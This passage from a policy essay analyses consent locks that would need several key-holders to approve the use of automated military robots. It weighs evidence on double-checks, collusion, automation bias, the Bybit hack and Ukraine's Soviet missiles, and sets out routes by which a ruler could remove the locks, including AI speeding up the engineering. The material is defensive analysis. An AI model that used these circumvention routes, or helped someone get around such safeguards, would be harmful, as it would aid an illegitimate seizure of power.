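| 3-of-3 models | 0.1% | 5.1% | 85.7% |

Requiring two of the three models to agree looks like the better rule here, because it improves on a single model in every column. Requiring all three would block about one rightful order in seven, and most of the extra protection it offers disappears if the models can fail together.

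Such a common-cause failure is likely enough to worry about. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, and some train on the output of a competitor's model. If the army sends all three models the same false report about infiltrators, all three may wrongly treat it as true. The companies also have the same customer. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, so one memo set the same terms for every supplier.

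A designer could reduce some of these connections by letting the army choose one model, the legislature another and the courts a third. Each institution would pay for and test its own model, and supply its own information about the crowd. The company supplying the legislature's model would then risk losing that contract if it gave in to the president. The president could still threaten the company's other contracts, as Trump did when he ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

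## Do second signers really check?

Hospitals probably use a two-person rule more often than any other institution. Before a nurse gives a child certain medicines, a second nurse has to check the drug and the dose. Children's hospitals have done this for decades, but until recently few researchers had measured whether it prevents mistakes.

The calculations of how many people must consent before automated forces can be used assumed that each signer would judge the order independently. Hospital wards are a good place to test whether people do this when a rule requires it, because researchers can watch staff and count how often they do.

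### Two nurses and one dose

In an *independent* double-check, the second nurse works out the answer without hearing the first nurse's. In a *primed* check, the first nurse reveals part of the answer, for example by naming the drug and dose while holding up the syringe. The second nurse is then likely to see what the first described.

Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, had observers follow 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses almost always did one, but only 36 of those checks, or 1%, were independent, even though the policy explained independence at length and included a flow chart.

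The mandatory checks made no measurable difference to the error rate. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without. The rates are high because the count includes departures from the hospital's procedures. Only 231 doses went without a full check, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

For other medicines the check was optional, and nurses asked for one about a quarter of the time. The odds of an error were 29% lower when they did, even though nearly all of these checks were primed too. Nurses may ask when they have a real doubt, which a colleague then takes seriously, or careful nurses may ask more often. If the first explanation is right, key-holders will check an unusual request better than one in a long series of routine requests.

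Other hospital research is limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review, found thirteen studies, only three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the thirteen measured harm to patients. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the two nurses checked the step that was wrong and did not notice the error.

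Nurses so rarely double-check independently in practice that researchers had to use simulations to study it. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomized trial published in March 2026, tested 82 nurses in simulations with errors planted among the medicines. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and pairs checking independently caught 77.7%. If the two nurses' mistakes had been unrelated, pairs should have caught about 88.6% (1 − 0.337²), so the second nurse added only about half the expected improvement.

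Some of the shortfall probably comes from errors that are hard for anyone to spot, and some comes from *social loafing*, which means making less effort because someone else is also responsible. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Adding a second person brought them no significant gain, while experienced nurses improved from 63.2% to 82.5%.

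The earlier threshold figures are too optimistic, even for honest key-holders with separate sources of information. A speaker who knows that a judge will also read the order may read it less carefully, and the judge may rely on the speaker in the same way.

There is also a correct dose, and both nurses want to find it. The second officer in a missile crew has a similar task, because the launch code is either valid or not. It is much harder to judge whether an order to clear a square is rightful, and somebody powerful may want the key-holder to judge wrongly. But a key-holder would see far fewer orders than a nurse sees syringes, and might check each one more carefully.

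### Two officials and one bribe

Banks and governments call their two-person rule the *four-eyes principle* and often recommend it against corruption. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it on 192 participants in Munich. One player, acting as a firm, could offer a bribe to another, acting as an official. The official could reject the bribe, or take it and then decide whether to do the firm a favor. The favor earned the firm 16 units and cost the public 24.

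The firm got its favor 25% of the time when one official decided and 47% of the time when two officials both had to agree, or 42% if the two had to split the bribe. If the two had decided independently, each with a 25% chance of agreeing, both would have agreed only about 6% of the time.

Either official could have blocked the deal. When a pair disagreed, they saw each other's choices and voted again. If they still disagreed, they had a minute to exchange messages, and if that didn't settle it, the honest choice won automatically. Schikora read the messages and concluded that arguments about profit crowded out concern for others. Each pair dealt with the same firm for ten rounds, and a deal counted as failed if an official took the bribe and did nothing. The pairs therefore did better partly by keeping their side of a corrupt bargain.

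In *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, Frank, Li and colleagues (2015) also found that groups behaved more corruptly than individuals in both China and Germany, except among German women.

Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch got a different result in *Do two bribe less than one?* They put the second person on the briber's side, so two people had to agree to pay. Requiring both to agree made no difference when the game lasted one round, but it reduced bribes when the game was repeated. The two people in each pair could not talk to each other.

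Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, noticed this and tested whether talking mattered. In an experiment with 177 people, a bribe worked only if two officials both accepted it, and some pairs could chat for 30 seconds first. Individual officials accepted bribes at about the same rate either way, 50% without the chat and 52% with it. But both members of a pair accepted 25% of bribes without the chat and 41% with it.

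The 25% is exactly what we would expect from two people deciding independently, each with a 50% chance. Talking made the officials agree with each other without making them noticeably greedier, and agreement helps a briber who needs two approvals. The study is weak evidence on its own because it was a student's seminar paper, the participants earned snacks, and a torn sheet of blank paper stood for the harm to society. But its result fits the pattern in the larger experiments.

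Two signers can also coordinate through a third person. Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, found that requiring two approvals reduced corruption by making bribers less certain of success. A go-between who knew the lowest bribe an official would accept eliminated this benefit. A president's chief of staff might similarly know what each key-holder wants.

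Cheats can also use information about past behavior to find each other. In *Trust and trustworthiness in the villain's dilemma* (Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues, 2025), groups of six played 30 rounds of a game in which they could cheat the experimenter together but had a reason to double-cross their partners. Collusion worked better when everyone could see what all the others had done before, and it tended to break down into betrayal when people knew less. A ruler could likewise use a public record of key-holders' approvals to work out whom to approach.

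Appointing a monitor doesn't ensure honesty. In the dice games of *Can Honesty Oaths, Peer Interaction, or Monitoring Mitigate Lying?*, pairs lied at least as much as individuals, even when one member had the job of monitoring the other.

These experiments resemble a plot more than the hospital studies do, because the second person is tempted, not just inattentive. But the players risked only a few euros or a snack, and nobody threatened them. In the games where pairs did worst, both officials profited from saying yes. An opposition leader with a key would often gain from saying no, so the experiments are a warning mainly about key-holders who share an interest in having the order carried out.

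### Agreeing with a machine

In a flattened chain of command, an AI would probably draft the order and summarize the reasons for it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite good evidence against it.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tested how people respond when a robot disagrees with them in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), which covers two experiments with 558 participants. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. After their first choice, a robot gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

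Asking people for an initial judgment is a common way to guard against undue influence. It didn't protect these participants because they were allowed to replace that judgment afterward.

Experience with AI affects how much people rely on its advice. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance leveled off among those who knew most. Neither study tested serving commanders or judges, so the exact rates may not apply to them.

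Evidence from real wars is more relevant but much harder to verify. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, an AI system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mostly to confirm that the person was male. According to the sources, the army knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

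The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants in this way. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The military's use of such a tool is therefore established, but the 20-second figure and the error rate come from anonymous testimony. Even if accurate, that testimony doesn't show how common such brief approvals were.

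The Pentagon official's figure for the 2026 campaign against Iran, 2,000 targets struck with AI help within 96 hours, averages one target every 2.9 minutes. That rate doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing each target, because many teams could have worked at once and officers could have reviewed some targets weeks earlier. The figure makes hurried approval a reasonable worry but doesn't establish that it happened.

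The same arithmetic applies to a lock. In the earlier example of fifty missions renewed every hour, a key-holder who never sleeps has 72 seconds for each signature. After a few days, the signer would probably act like the officer in the Lavender report, whatever the law required.

### Several signers, one false screen

On February 21, 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in ether from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that needed signatures from several authorized people. The signers' screens showed what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own wallets, but the transaction they approved gave the thieves control of the wallet.

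The signers included Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who had strong reasons to protect the money. The thieves did not have to bribe the signers, threaten them or steal their keys. In the 2022 Ronin theft, by contrast, the thief stole the keys and forged the approvals.

The Bybit hack is strong evidence only that adding signers doesn't help if they all rely on the same false display. Requiring several key-holders to approve the use of automated forces has the same weakness if one supplier's tampered devices can mislead them all. Each key-holder therefore needs a device from a different supplier, maintained by their own staff. They could also call each other on a separate telephone line and read out the order's place and time and the first few characters of its hash. If one device shows a false order, these details won't match.

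Devices that work correctly can still display a false briefing, so key-holders also need their own sources of information, such as the access to local officials and cameras suggested for an advocate in court.

### Conditions for a real check

A lock can enforce some of what a useful second check needs, but the rest depends on people:

| Condition | What the lock can enforce | What it can't enforce |
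|---|---|---|
| Separate information | Signatures come from separately supplied devices | Each key-holder consults a different witness |
| Time to decide | No approval counts until a set time after the order arrives | Anyone reads the order during that time |
| A recorded reason | An approval with unanswered questions is invalid | The answers are honest |
| Protection for refusal | Nobody outside the panel sees who refused | The ruler can't guess |
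| Test orders | An approved test order moves no machine | Key-holders take real orders as seriously |

The minimum time can be short for a small mission. In the 2026 nursing trial, independent checking added about five minutes for each set of medicines, which is an acceptable delay before a flood rescue. Sending key-holders fewer requests would save more time. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists heavy workloads, frequent interruptions and a belief that the check isn't necessary among the reasons nurses skip it. It also warns that a documented check may not have been independent.

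A key-holder's recorded reason has to be more than a tick in a box. In a 2010 simulation cited in ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, second nurses caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with an ordinary checklist, compared with 80% when the checklist specifically prompted them to verify the patient's identity. A form for robot orders could include questions about how many people are in the square, who counted them, and what the police have already tried. The key-holder should have to write the answers, because an AI that drafted the order could fill them in perfectly.

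Refusing to sign is harder than noticing a problem, and Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale in the early 1960s are more relevant to refusal than the bribery games are. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. In one standard version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the strongest shock. When two actors posing as volunteers sat beside the real one and refused to continue, only 4 of 40 volunteers reached the strongest shock. When somebody else pressed the switch and the volunteer only helped with the procedure, 37 of 40 continued to the end.

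Some volunteers suspected that the shocks were fake, and the experimenter had no power to punish anyone. But the last result is still worrying for a lock, because a key-holder who signs is also doing a supporting task for harm that something else carries out. The result with two refusers suggests letting key-holders see when a colleague refuses, since that gives people courage. The bribery experiments seem to conflict with this, but they concern talking beforehand, which helps people collude.

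A lock could get most of the benefits of both secret voting and discussion by changing what key-holders learn and when. Suppose a 3-of-5 panel votes in secret, without discussion, and three approve. The lock then shows the panel that two members refused, with their written reasons but not their names, and waits ten minutes. During that time, members may withdraw an approval but may not change a refusal to an approval. A nervous approver can therefore join the refusers, and a ruler can't use the ten minutes to win anyone over. The rule would also stop a persuasive machine from talking a key-holder out of a correct refusal, though not out of a correct approval. The drawback is that a key-holder paid by a foreign power could write an alarming reason and frighten others out of approving a rightful order.

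Wrongful orders would also be rare, which makes them easier to miss. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that observers in a simulated baggage search missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. Airports deal with the problem by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, so that screeners keep finding something.

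Key-holders could occasionally get test orders that they ought to refuse. Each one should be plainly wrongful, such as an order to surround a newspaper's offices on election night, so that refusing is correct whether or not it is a test. The order would name robots that don't exist, so approving it would deploy nothing.

Tests would also show whether signers really check, which approval statistics couldn't show for the surveillance court, because the people who write a test know the right answer. A signer who refuses wrongful orders only half the time would have a 12.5% chance of passing three tests in a row, so a few tests a year would expose most signers who approve orders without checking them.

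The results would be dangerous if a president ran the tests or could read the scores, because they would show which key-holders were most likely to sign.

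## Could a ruler remove the keys?

A ruler who expects the speaker and the judge to refuse can try to get rid of the lock instead. This is worth more to him than frightening the judge into signing one order, which gives him the robots for only one night. If he frightens the judge into signing a change to the lock, he may not have to frighten anyone to use the robots after that.

### Changing the rule or the people

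How easily a ruler can repeal a consent rule depends on who made it. A defense department can rewrite its own directive with one official's signature. Repealing a statute takes a vote of the legislature, and changing a constitutional rule usually takes a larger majority, but a popular leader may have that majority. In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's alliance won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament with just over half the vote. A year later it passed a new constitution, five weeks after introducing the draft.

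The consent requirement may also have to outlast the political system that created it. In a summary on PolicyEd, Sonia Mittal and Barry Weingast cite research finding that most new constitutions fail and that the median democracy lasts sixteen years. An army could easily keep a type of robot in service that long, though the research doesn't measure how often leaders repeal a particular safeguard.

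If the robots themselves enforce the consent requirement, they would still need three signatures after the law was repealed, until someone modified them. But repeal would make it lawful to order engineers to do so and would take away their best reason to refuse.

A ruler can replace the key-holders only with the help of whoever appoints them. On May 1, 2021, the first day of a new legislature in El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele's party and its allies dismissed all five judges of the constitutional chamber and the attorney general, and installed successors the same night. If those judges had held a key, it would have changed hands within hours, in full public view. A lock could slow this down by not accepting a new key-holder's key for sixty days, while a deputy chosen earlier signs instead. A ruler could also threaten the key-holders, which is less visible than dismissing them and requires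 only a few loyal police.

A ruler could bypass the key-holders by declaring an exception, while leaving them and the rule in place. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, may have done this to the December 1991 agreement that gave the leaders of Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine a say in nuclear use. According to Sinovets and Budjeryn's *Interpreting the Bomb* (2017), he allegedly issued a secret decree that let him skip consulting them in an emergency. The evidence is a remark that Kazakhstan's president made to the French foreign minister on January 25, 1992. If the decree existed, the requirement for a joint decision had lasted about five weeks. The other leaders had a special telephone for consultation, but the weapons could be launched even if nobody answered it.

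A robot that checks signatures would not act on a decree like Yeltsin's unless its designers had already given it an emergency mode that one person could switch on.

### Changing the machines, or using different ones

A ruler can also target the root of trust. If one employee can sign software updates, he could remove the keys in perhaps a day with that employee's help. If updates need the key-holders' approval, he has to alter or replace hardware in the machines one by one, which takes workshops, parts and skilled people. Outsiders probably wouldn't notice either change unless they had the right to inspect the robots.

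A ruler can also leave the locked robots in their depots and use others. Forethought warns that a head of state could abuse procurement procedures to build a personal guard, and that AI could make such a buildup much faster and easier to hide. Reorganizing an existing force is even faster. In April 2016 Vladimir Putin created a National Guard that answers directly to him, mostly from interior ministry troops.

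If a consent rule applies only to "army robots", a ruler could avoid it by moving robots out of the army. Forethought would judge factories and general-purpose robots by what someone could quickly turn them into, whatever their official purpose. A consent rule could use the same test, but it would then cover many warehouse and hospital robots, and lawmakers would soon come under pressure to narrow it.

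The times below are rough judgments, since no ruler is known to have tried any of this against a lock on automated forces.

| Route | Whose help the ruler needs | How visible it is | How long it might take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal the rule | Whoever made it | Public for a law; a department may change its own rules quietly | Days for a directive, weeks or months for a law |
| Replace the key-holders | Whoever appoints them | Public | Hours to months |
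| Threaten the key-holders | A few police or soldiers | Hidden until one of them talks | Hours |
| Declare an exception | Officials who will certify it | Usually public, but a decree can be secret | Minutes, if the machines have an emergency mode |
| Take over updates or master keys | Whoever signs the software, or engineers and workshops | Low without outside inspection | A day to many months |
| Build or transfer a second force | Suppliers, budget officials, commanders | New factories are hard to hide, transfers less so | Days for a transfer, months or years for new machines |

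### Ukraine's inherited missiles

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine was left with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn, 2022) counts 176 intercontinental missiles with 1,240 warheads, 44 bombers with about 600 cruise missiles, and some 2,600 smaller weapons. Strategic weapons remained in Ukraine for more than four years, until the last warheads left for Russia in 1996, and Moscow had the codes throughout.

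Ukraine had more complete possession of the nuclear warheads than historians once thought. Mariana Budjeryn wrote in a book that the central warhead stores stayed under Moscow's control. In a later discussion of the book, she accepts that Ukraine took over the stores in 1992 (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025, *The Disintegration of the USSR*). Retired Russian officers told Steven Pifer, a former American diplomat, that only Ukrainians had guarded the warheads.

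Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, mainly wanted the power to stop a launch. He feared that Russia might fire missiles from Ukrainian soil and that Ukrainians would suffer the retaliation. On April 2, 1992, his Defense Council met with the country's leading nuclear and missile experts. Yakiv Aizenberg, who ran the missile guidance firm Khartron, confirmed that Ukraine could not add a "blocking button" to the control system unless Russia agreed. A week later, parliament still ordered the development of technical means to prevent a launch.

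By September Kravchuk had settled for a spoken code, which he shared with General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, the commander of the missile army in Ukraine. Mikhtyuk was not to carry out an order from Moscow without it. Ukrainian officials described the arrangement to American diplomats with some confidence, but no equipment enforced it, and it was never tested in a crisis. De Andreis and Calogero write that the leadership in Moscow could bypass lower commanders and fire land-based missiles directly. If that worked for the missiles in Ukraine, Moscow could have fired them even if Mikhtyuk refused.

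Kravchuk got even this limited key only because a general, Mikhtyuk, was in the chain of command between Moscow and the missiles. A parliament that tries to require its consent for the use of robots a president already controls may get the same answer Aizenberg gave, and in a flattened chain of command it would have no officer like Mikhtyuk to rely on.

### Six to eighteen months

Gaining the power to launch was a separate problem. Sinovets and Budjeryn cite 1993 estimates that it would take Ukraine six to eighteen months. Time magazine reported that senior Russian officers expected Ukraine to need six months to a year to break the codes, though those officers had good reason to alarm Western governments. In mid-1993 Ukraine's space agency estimated that a lasting arsenal would require a control and guidance system for the newer missiles, a uranium enrichment plant and a warhead factory,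 at a total cost of about $3 billion.

The cruise missiles looked easier. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, called their locks "just gimmicks designed to buy time."

*Could Ukraine Have Retained Soviet Nuclear Weapons?* (2022), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, argues that Ukraine had no way to keep the weapons. An article in War on the Rocks argues that Ukraine's scientists and factories were a bigger asset than the weapons, and would have let it take direct control of part of the arsenal. The two pieces disagree partly because they address different tasks. Gaining control of some missiles is much easier than maintaining an arsenal for decades, and Ukraine couldn't replace warheads as they aged.

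The estimates remain untested. Kravchuk later said Ukraine never seriously considered taking control, and General Anatoliy Lopata, a former chief of the General Staff, said nobody had asked his staff to plan for it.

The codes kept Ukraine from using the weapons while other governments threatened and bargained, but didn't make it give them up. In December 1991 US Secretary of State James Baker said that the new states could decide on nuclear use collectively, but that Washington opposed any additional independent command. Russian officers warned that interference with their control systems would be a direct military threat to Russia, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Ukraine Special Weapons*. In January 1994 the United States, Russia and Ukraine agreed on terms, which included reactor fuel for Ukraine and security assurances.

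### What a ruler at home has that Ukraine lacked

A Ukrainian company called Monolit built the coded locks for Soviet ballistic missiles, but the center that designed them was in St. Petersburg, Russia. By contrast, a ruler whose country makes its own robots has the factory, the designers, the drawings and the repair manuals, so he can order the people who built the robots' locks to remove them.

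A ruler's task is also smaller than Ukraine's. His robots only have to reach the square outside parliament, so he doesn't need the kind of satellite data Ukraine needed to aim missiles at another continent. If 400 of his 4,000 robots are enough to seize the capital, he can leave the keys on the other 3,600. And foreign governments that would threaten war over stolen nuclear weapons may treat a few hundred altered robots as an internal matter.

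Alarms may also work in the ruler's favor. De Andreis and Calogero report that when someone attempted an unauthorized launch at a Soviet missile center, the system automatically alerted a central command post near Moscow, which could deactivate the missiles. A ruler is the central command, so a similar alarm would alert him that his own engineers had started removing the keys.

A ruler is worse off than Ukraine in one respect. Ukraine's engineers would have been arming their own country against a neighbor that claimed part of its territory. Engineers who have to remove parliament's key from a robot can guess that the ruler wants to use it against citizens, and some of them may tell a journalist.

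Designers could deliberately give a ruler some of the disadvantages Ukraine had. The legislature could hire a separate company to design the lock chip and keep the drawings. Someone outside the army could hold the master keys, and tampering alarms could alert a court and several newspapers at once. A foreign chip designer would be harder for the ruler to intimidate, as the designers in St. Petersburg were for Kyiv, but the designer's government would gain leverage over the country's defenses.

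### Why rulers ever accept limits

Most limits on rulers have no technical mechanism to enforce them, yet some have lasted for centuries. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, explains this as a problem of coordination among citizens. In his account, a limit lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that leaders do better by keeping to it than by breaking it. This requires enough people to react together when a leader oversteps.

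In a simple version, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups. He takes property worth 3 from the first group. Each group loses 1 if it resists, and resistance succeeds only if both groups join. The second group would lose 1 by helping and gain nothing immediately, so it is tempted to do nothing, especially if the ruler offers it a share. It will help only if it expects the first group to help in return when the ruler targets the second. Both groups also have to agree on what counts as overstepping, so a clear constitutional limit is useful even though no court can physically enforce it.

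In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), the economist Roger Myerson explains why a ruler might want limits on his own power. In his account, a leader competing for power promises rewards to supporters but is tempted to break those promises once he has won. Supporters foresee this, so a leader whom nobody can hold to account attracts few of them. He can do better by organizing them into a court that could remove him.

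Suppose a ruler has ten captains and owes each of them 5% of his revenue. If he cheats one captain in private, he saves that 5% and loses a tenth of his strength, which he may not need in peacetime. But if the captains meet regularly, hear about it and all desert, he loses all of his strength. That risk makes him much less likely to cheat, and because the captains know this, more people are willing to fight for him.

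### When the ruler no longer needs supporters

A ruler whose force is fully automated has no captains to recruit with promises, so the reason Myerson gives for a ruler to accept a court no longer applies. A ruler might sincerely agree to require several people's consent while he still needs soldiers, then regret it once robots have replaced them.

A ruler may have reason to leave the keys in place for longer if he still needs other people, such as investors. Myerson's *Capitalist Investment and Political Liberalization* (2008) describes a ruler who accepts more political risk because investors would otherwise fear that he will seize their assets. He would still need those investors even if he had robots that could clear a square. But Forethought warns that a government able to live off taxes on AI companies would have less reason to care whether its citizens prosper, as already happens in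 some countries with oil.

Weingast's argument depends on citizens being able to hurt the ruler by acting together. If the ruler can defeat both groups with machines, their agreement about the constitution no longer protects them. The argument still holds while he depends on police, human soldiers or officers who command other robots, and a lock strengthens it by making violations easier to recognize. Anyone with access to the public record could check whether robots moved without the required signatures, whereas people can argue for weeks about whether a protest was an insurrection. After a breach, everyone would therefore learn at the same time that the ruler had exceeded his powers.

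Removing the keys can signal a power grab, but the signal is useful only if someone is strong enough to act on it. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain dictators only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, which strengthens possible challengers and leaves the leader less discretion over power and resources. By that standard, a judge whose only power is a key is in a weak position. A speaker who also controls the maintenance budget, or a governor whose officers command some of the robots, would still have some power after the ruler removed the keys.

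### Forethought's answer

Forethought accepts that someone trying to seize power could remove some safeguards, but gives several reasons to adopt them anyway. No single party can remove every safeguard. A government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, for example, and other powerful people may resist losing their share in decisions. Removing safeguards also gets harder as they become established and well justified, and is more difficult to defend if they barely slow down ordinary work.

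The contract example is weaker than it looked in 2025. The American government could not make Anthropic change its terms in 2026, but it could declare the company a supply-chain risk and turn to other companies. A shared key is harder to get around than a contract, provided that the robots stop working when one of the parties leaves.

Forethought also suggests that many would-be autocrats would act only if they already had the means. This is probably its best argument for locks. A president who loses an election and already commands 4,000 obedient robots only has to decide whether to use them. If he first has to win over engineers and wait several weeks, there is time for him to reconsider and for the engineers to tell others. Locks give much less protection against a leader who has planned the seizure for years.

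### Comparing the clocks

Forethought's case rests on cost and resistance, but Ukraine suggests looking at time as well. Let W be the time a ruler needs to remove the lock from enough machines, D the time until others notice, and R the time they need to stop him. The warning is useful only if

D + R < W

Suppose the ruler's workshops can replace the lock chips in 20 robots a day, so the 400 he needs take 20 days. Inspectors test ten robots a day, picked at random from all 4,000. On the first day they have about a 5% chance of picking an altered one, and the chance rises as the number of altered robots grows. By the end of the tenth day, when the ruler has half the robots he needs, the inspectors have a 94% chance of having found at least one.

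The table extends the example and assumes that others need three days to stop him. All the figures are illustrative.

| How the ruler removes the lock | W | D | R | Can others stop him in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer signs an update | 1 day | 7 days | 3 days | No |
| Workshops refit 400 robots | 20 days | 10 days | 3 days | Yes |
| Workshops do the same work ten times faster | 2 days | 2 days | 3 days | No |
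| Any change to the lock must wait 30 days after a public notice | 30 days | 1 day | 3 days | Yes |

A compulsory wait gives the most protection for the least effort. The lock would reject any change to its own rules until notice of the change had been public for 30 days, even if every key-holder had signed. A ruler who threatened them all into signing would then have to keep them frightened for a month while everyone knew what they had signed. The wait would also leave any security flaw in the lock open for a month, though the army could keep affected robots switched off in the meantime.

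Actual response times vary widely. South Korea's National Assembly voted to end martial law about two and a half hours after the president declared it. An appeals court took 503 days to find the Los Angeles deployment illegal. A vote or ruling counts as a response only if somebody can enforce it, so R must include the time loyal officers take to act.

People may also notice the work and misread it. In 1993 the Russian military and the CIA reportedly detected Ukrainian attempts to interfere with the missile control system. Sinovets and Budjeryn find these reports hard to corroborate or to distinguish from Russian efforts to raise the alarm. A ruler could describe the new chips as a security upgrade, and inspectors who had already raised two false alarms that year might hesitate to raise a third. It would help to have a fixed rule that takes robots out of service if their locks have changed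 without notice, whatever the explanation.

### When AI does the engineering

The Ukrainian estimates assumed human engineers. If AI did comparable work ten times faster, the estimated 6 to 18 months would become 18 to 55 days. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, working unaided, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. A defense that relies on the attacker needing years of expert labor is getting weaker, although a sealed chip is a different kind of target from a network and some physical steps will stay slow.

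Using AI also means fewer people know about the plan and could leak it. If each person has a 5% chance of leaking, as in the earlier example of plotting officers, a team of fifty engineers would keep the secret only 8% of the time, while three people directing an AI would keep it 86% of the time. Forethought therefore wants AI systems to refuse to help anyone get around security measures, as a human engineer might.

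The people defending the lock could also use AI to search its software for flaws before the first robot leaves the factory. If the chip does only a few things, they might use AI to prove mathematically that its program follows its rules. AI monitoring could cut D from days to minutes. R is much harder to shorten, because legislators still have to meet, judges read, and officers decide whom to obey. As AI speeds up removal, the response will probably become the slowest part of the defense.

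So the best obstacles are ones that engineering can't speed up, such as a compulsory wait, or hardware that someone has to replace by hand in every machine. In the example above, if the refit went ten times faster, inspectors would have only a 40% chance of finding an altered robot on the first day, and the ruler would be ready by the end of the second day.

### Locks before robots, or robots before locks

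A country can adopt the consent requirement before it automates its forces, or try to add it afterward. The bargaining is quite different in the two cases.

A leader can gain from accepting a lock in advance. Posner and Vermeule (2007), in *The Credible Executive*, point out that a well-meaning president can't easily prove it, because a badly motivated one would make the same speeches. Distrustful legislators then withhold powers that they would gladly give a well-meaning president. Accepting a lock can show good faith, since a president who never meant to send robots against parliament gives up little by doing so. Legislators might then pay for robots that they would otherwise refuse. Forethought adds that nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people have reason to want protection from one another.

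Once a president has the robots, he no longer needs to prove anything to get them. He has to agree to the consent requirement, and his own army has to put it in place. Outsiders must also make sure that he hands over every machine. In 1994 a senior American defense official could only estimate that Russia had between 6,000 and 13,000 smaller nuclear warheads. A much smaller error in the count would be enough to hide 400 robots out of 4,000.

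A drawback of early adoption is that lawmakers would be writing rules for machines they have hardly seen. Laws are harder to pass than company policies, but also harder to remove. It may be sensible to build the lock chip, the public log and the compulsory wait into the first machines and debate the thresholds later, as long as any change to a threshold has to go through the same wait.

The deadline for installing a lock could come well before robots outnumber soldiers. Davidson thinks a tenth of the machines could be enough for a coup. If he is right, the deadline depends on how many unlocked robots it would take to hold the capital. A legislature that isn't ready to design a lock could cap unlocked machines below that number and fund more machines only once the lock works.
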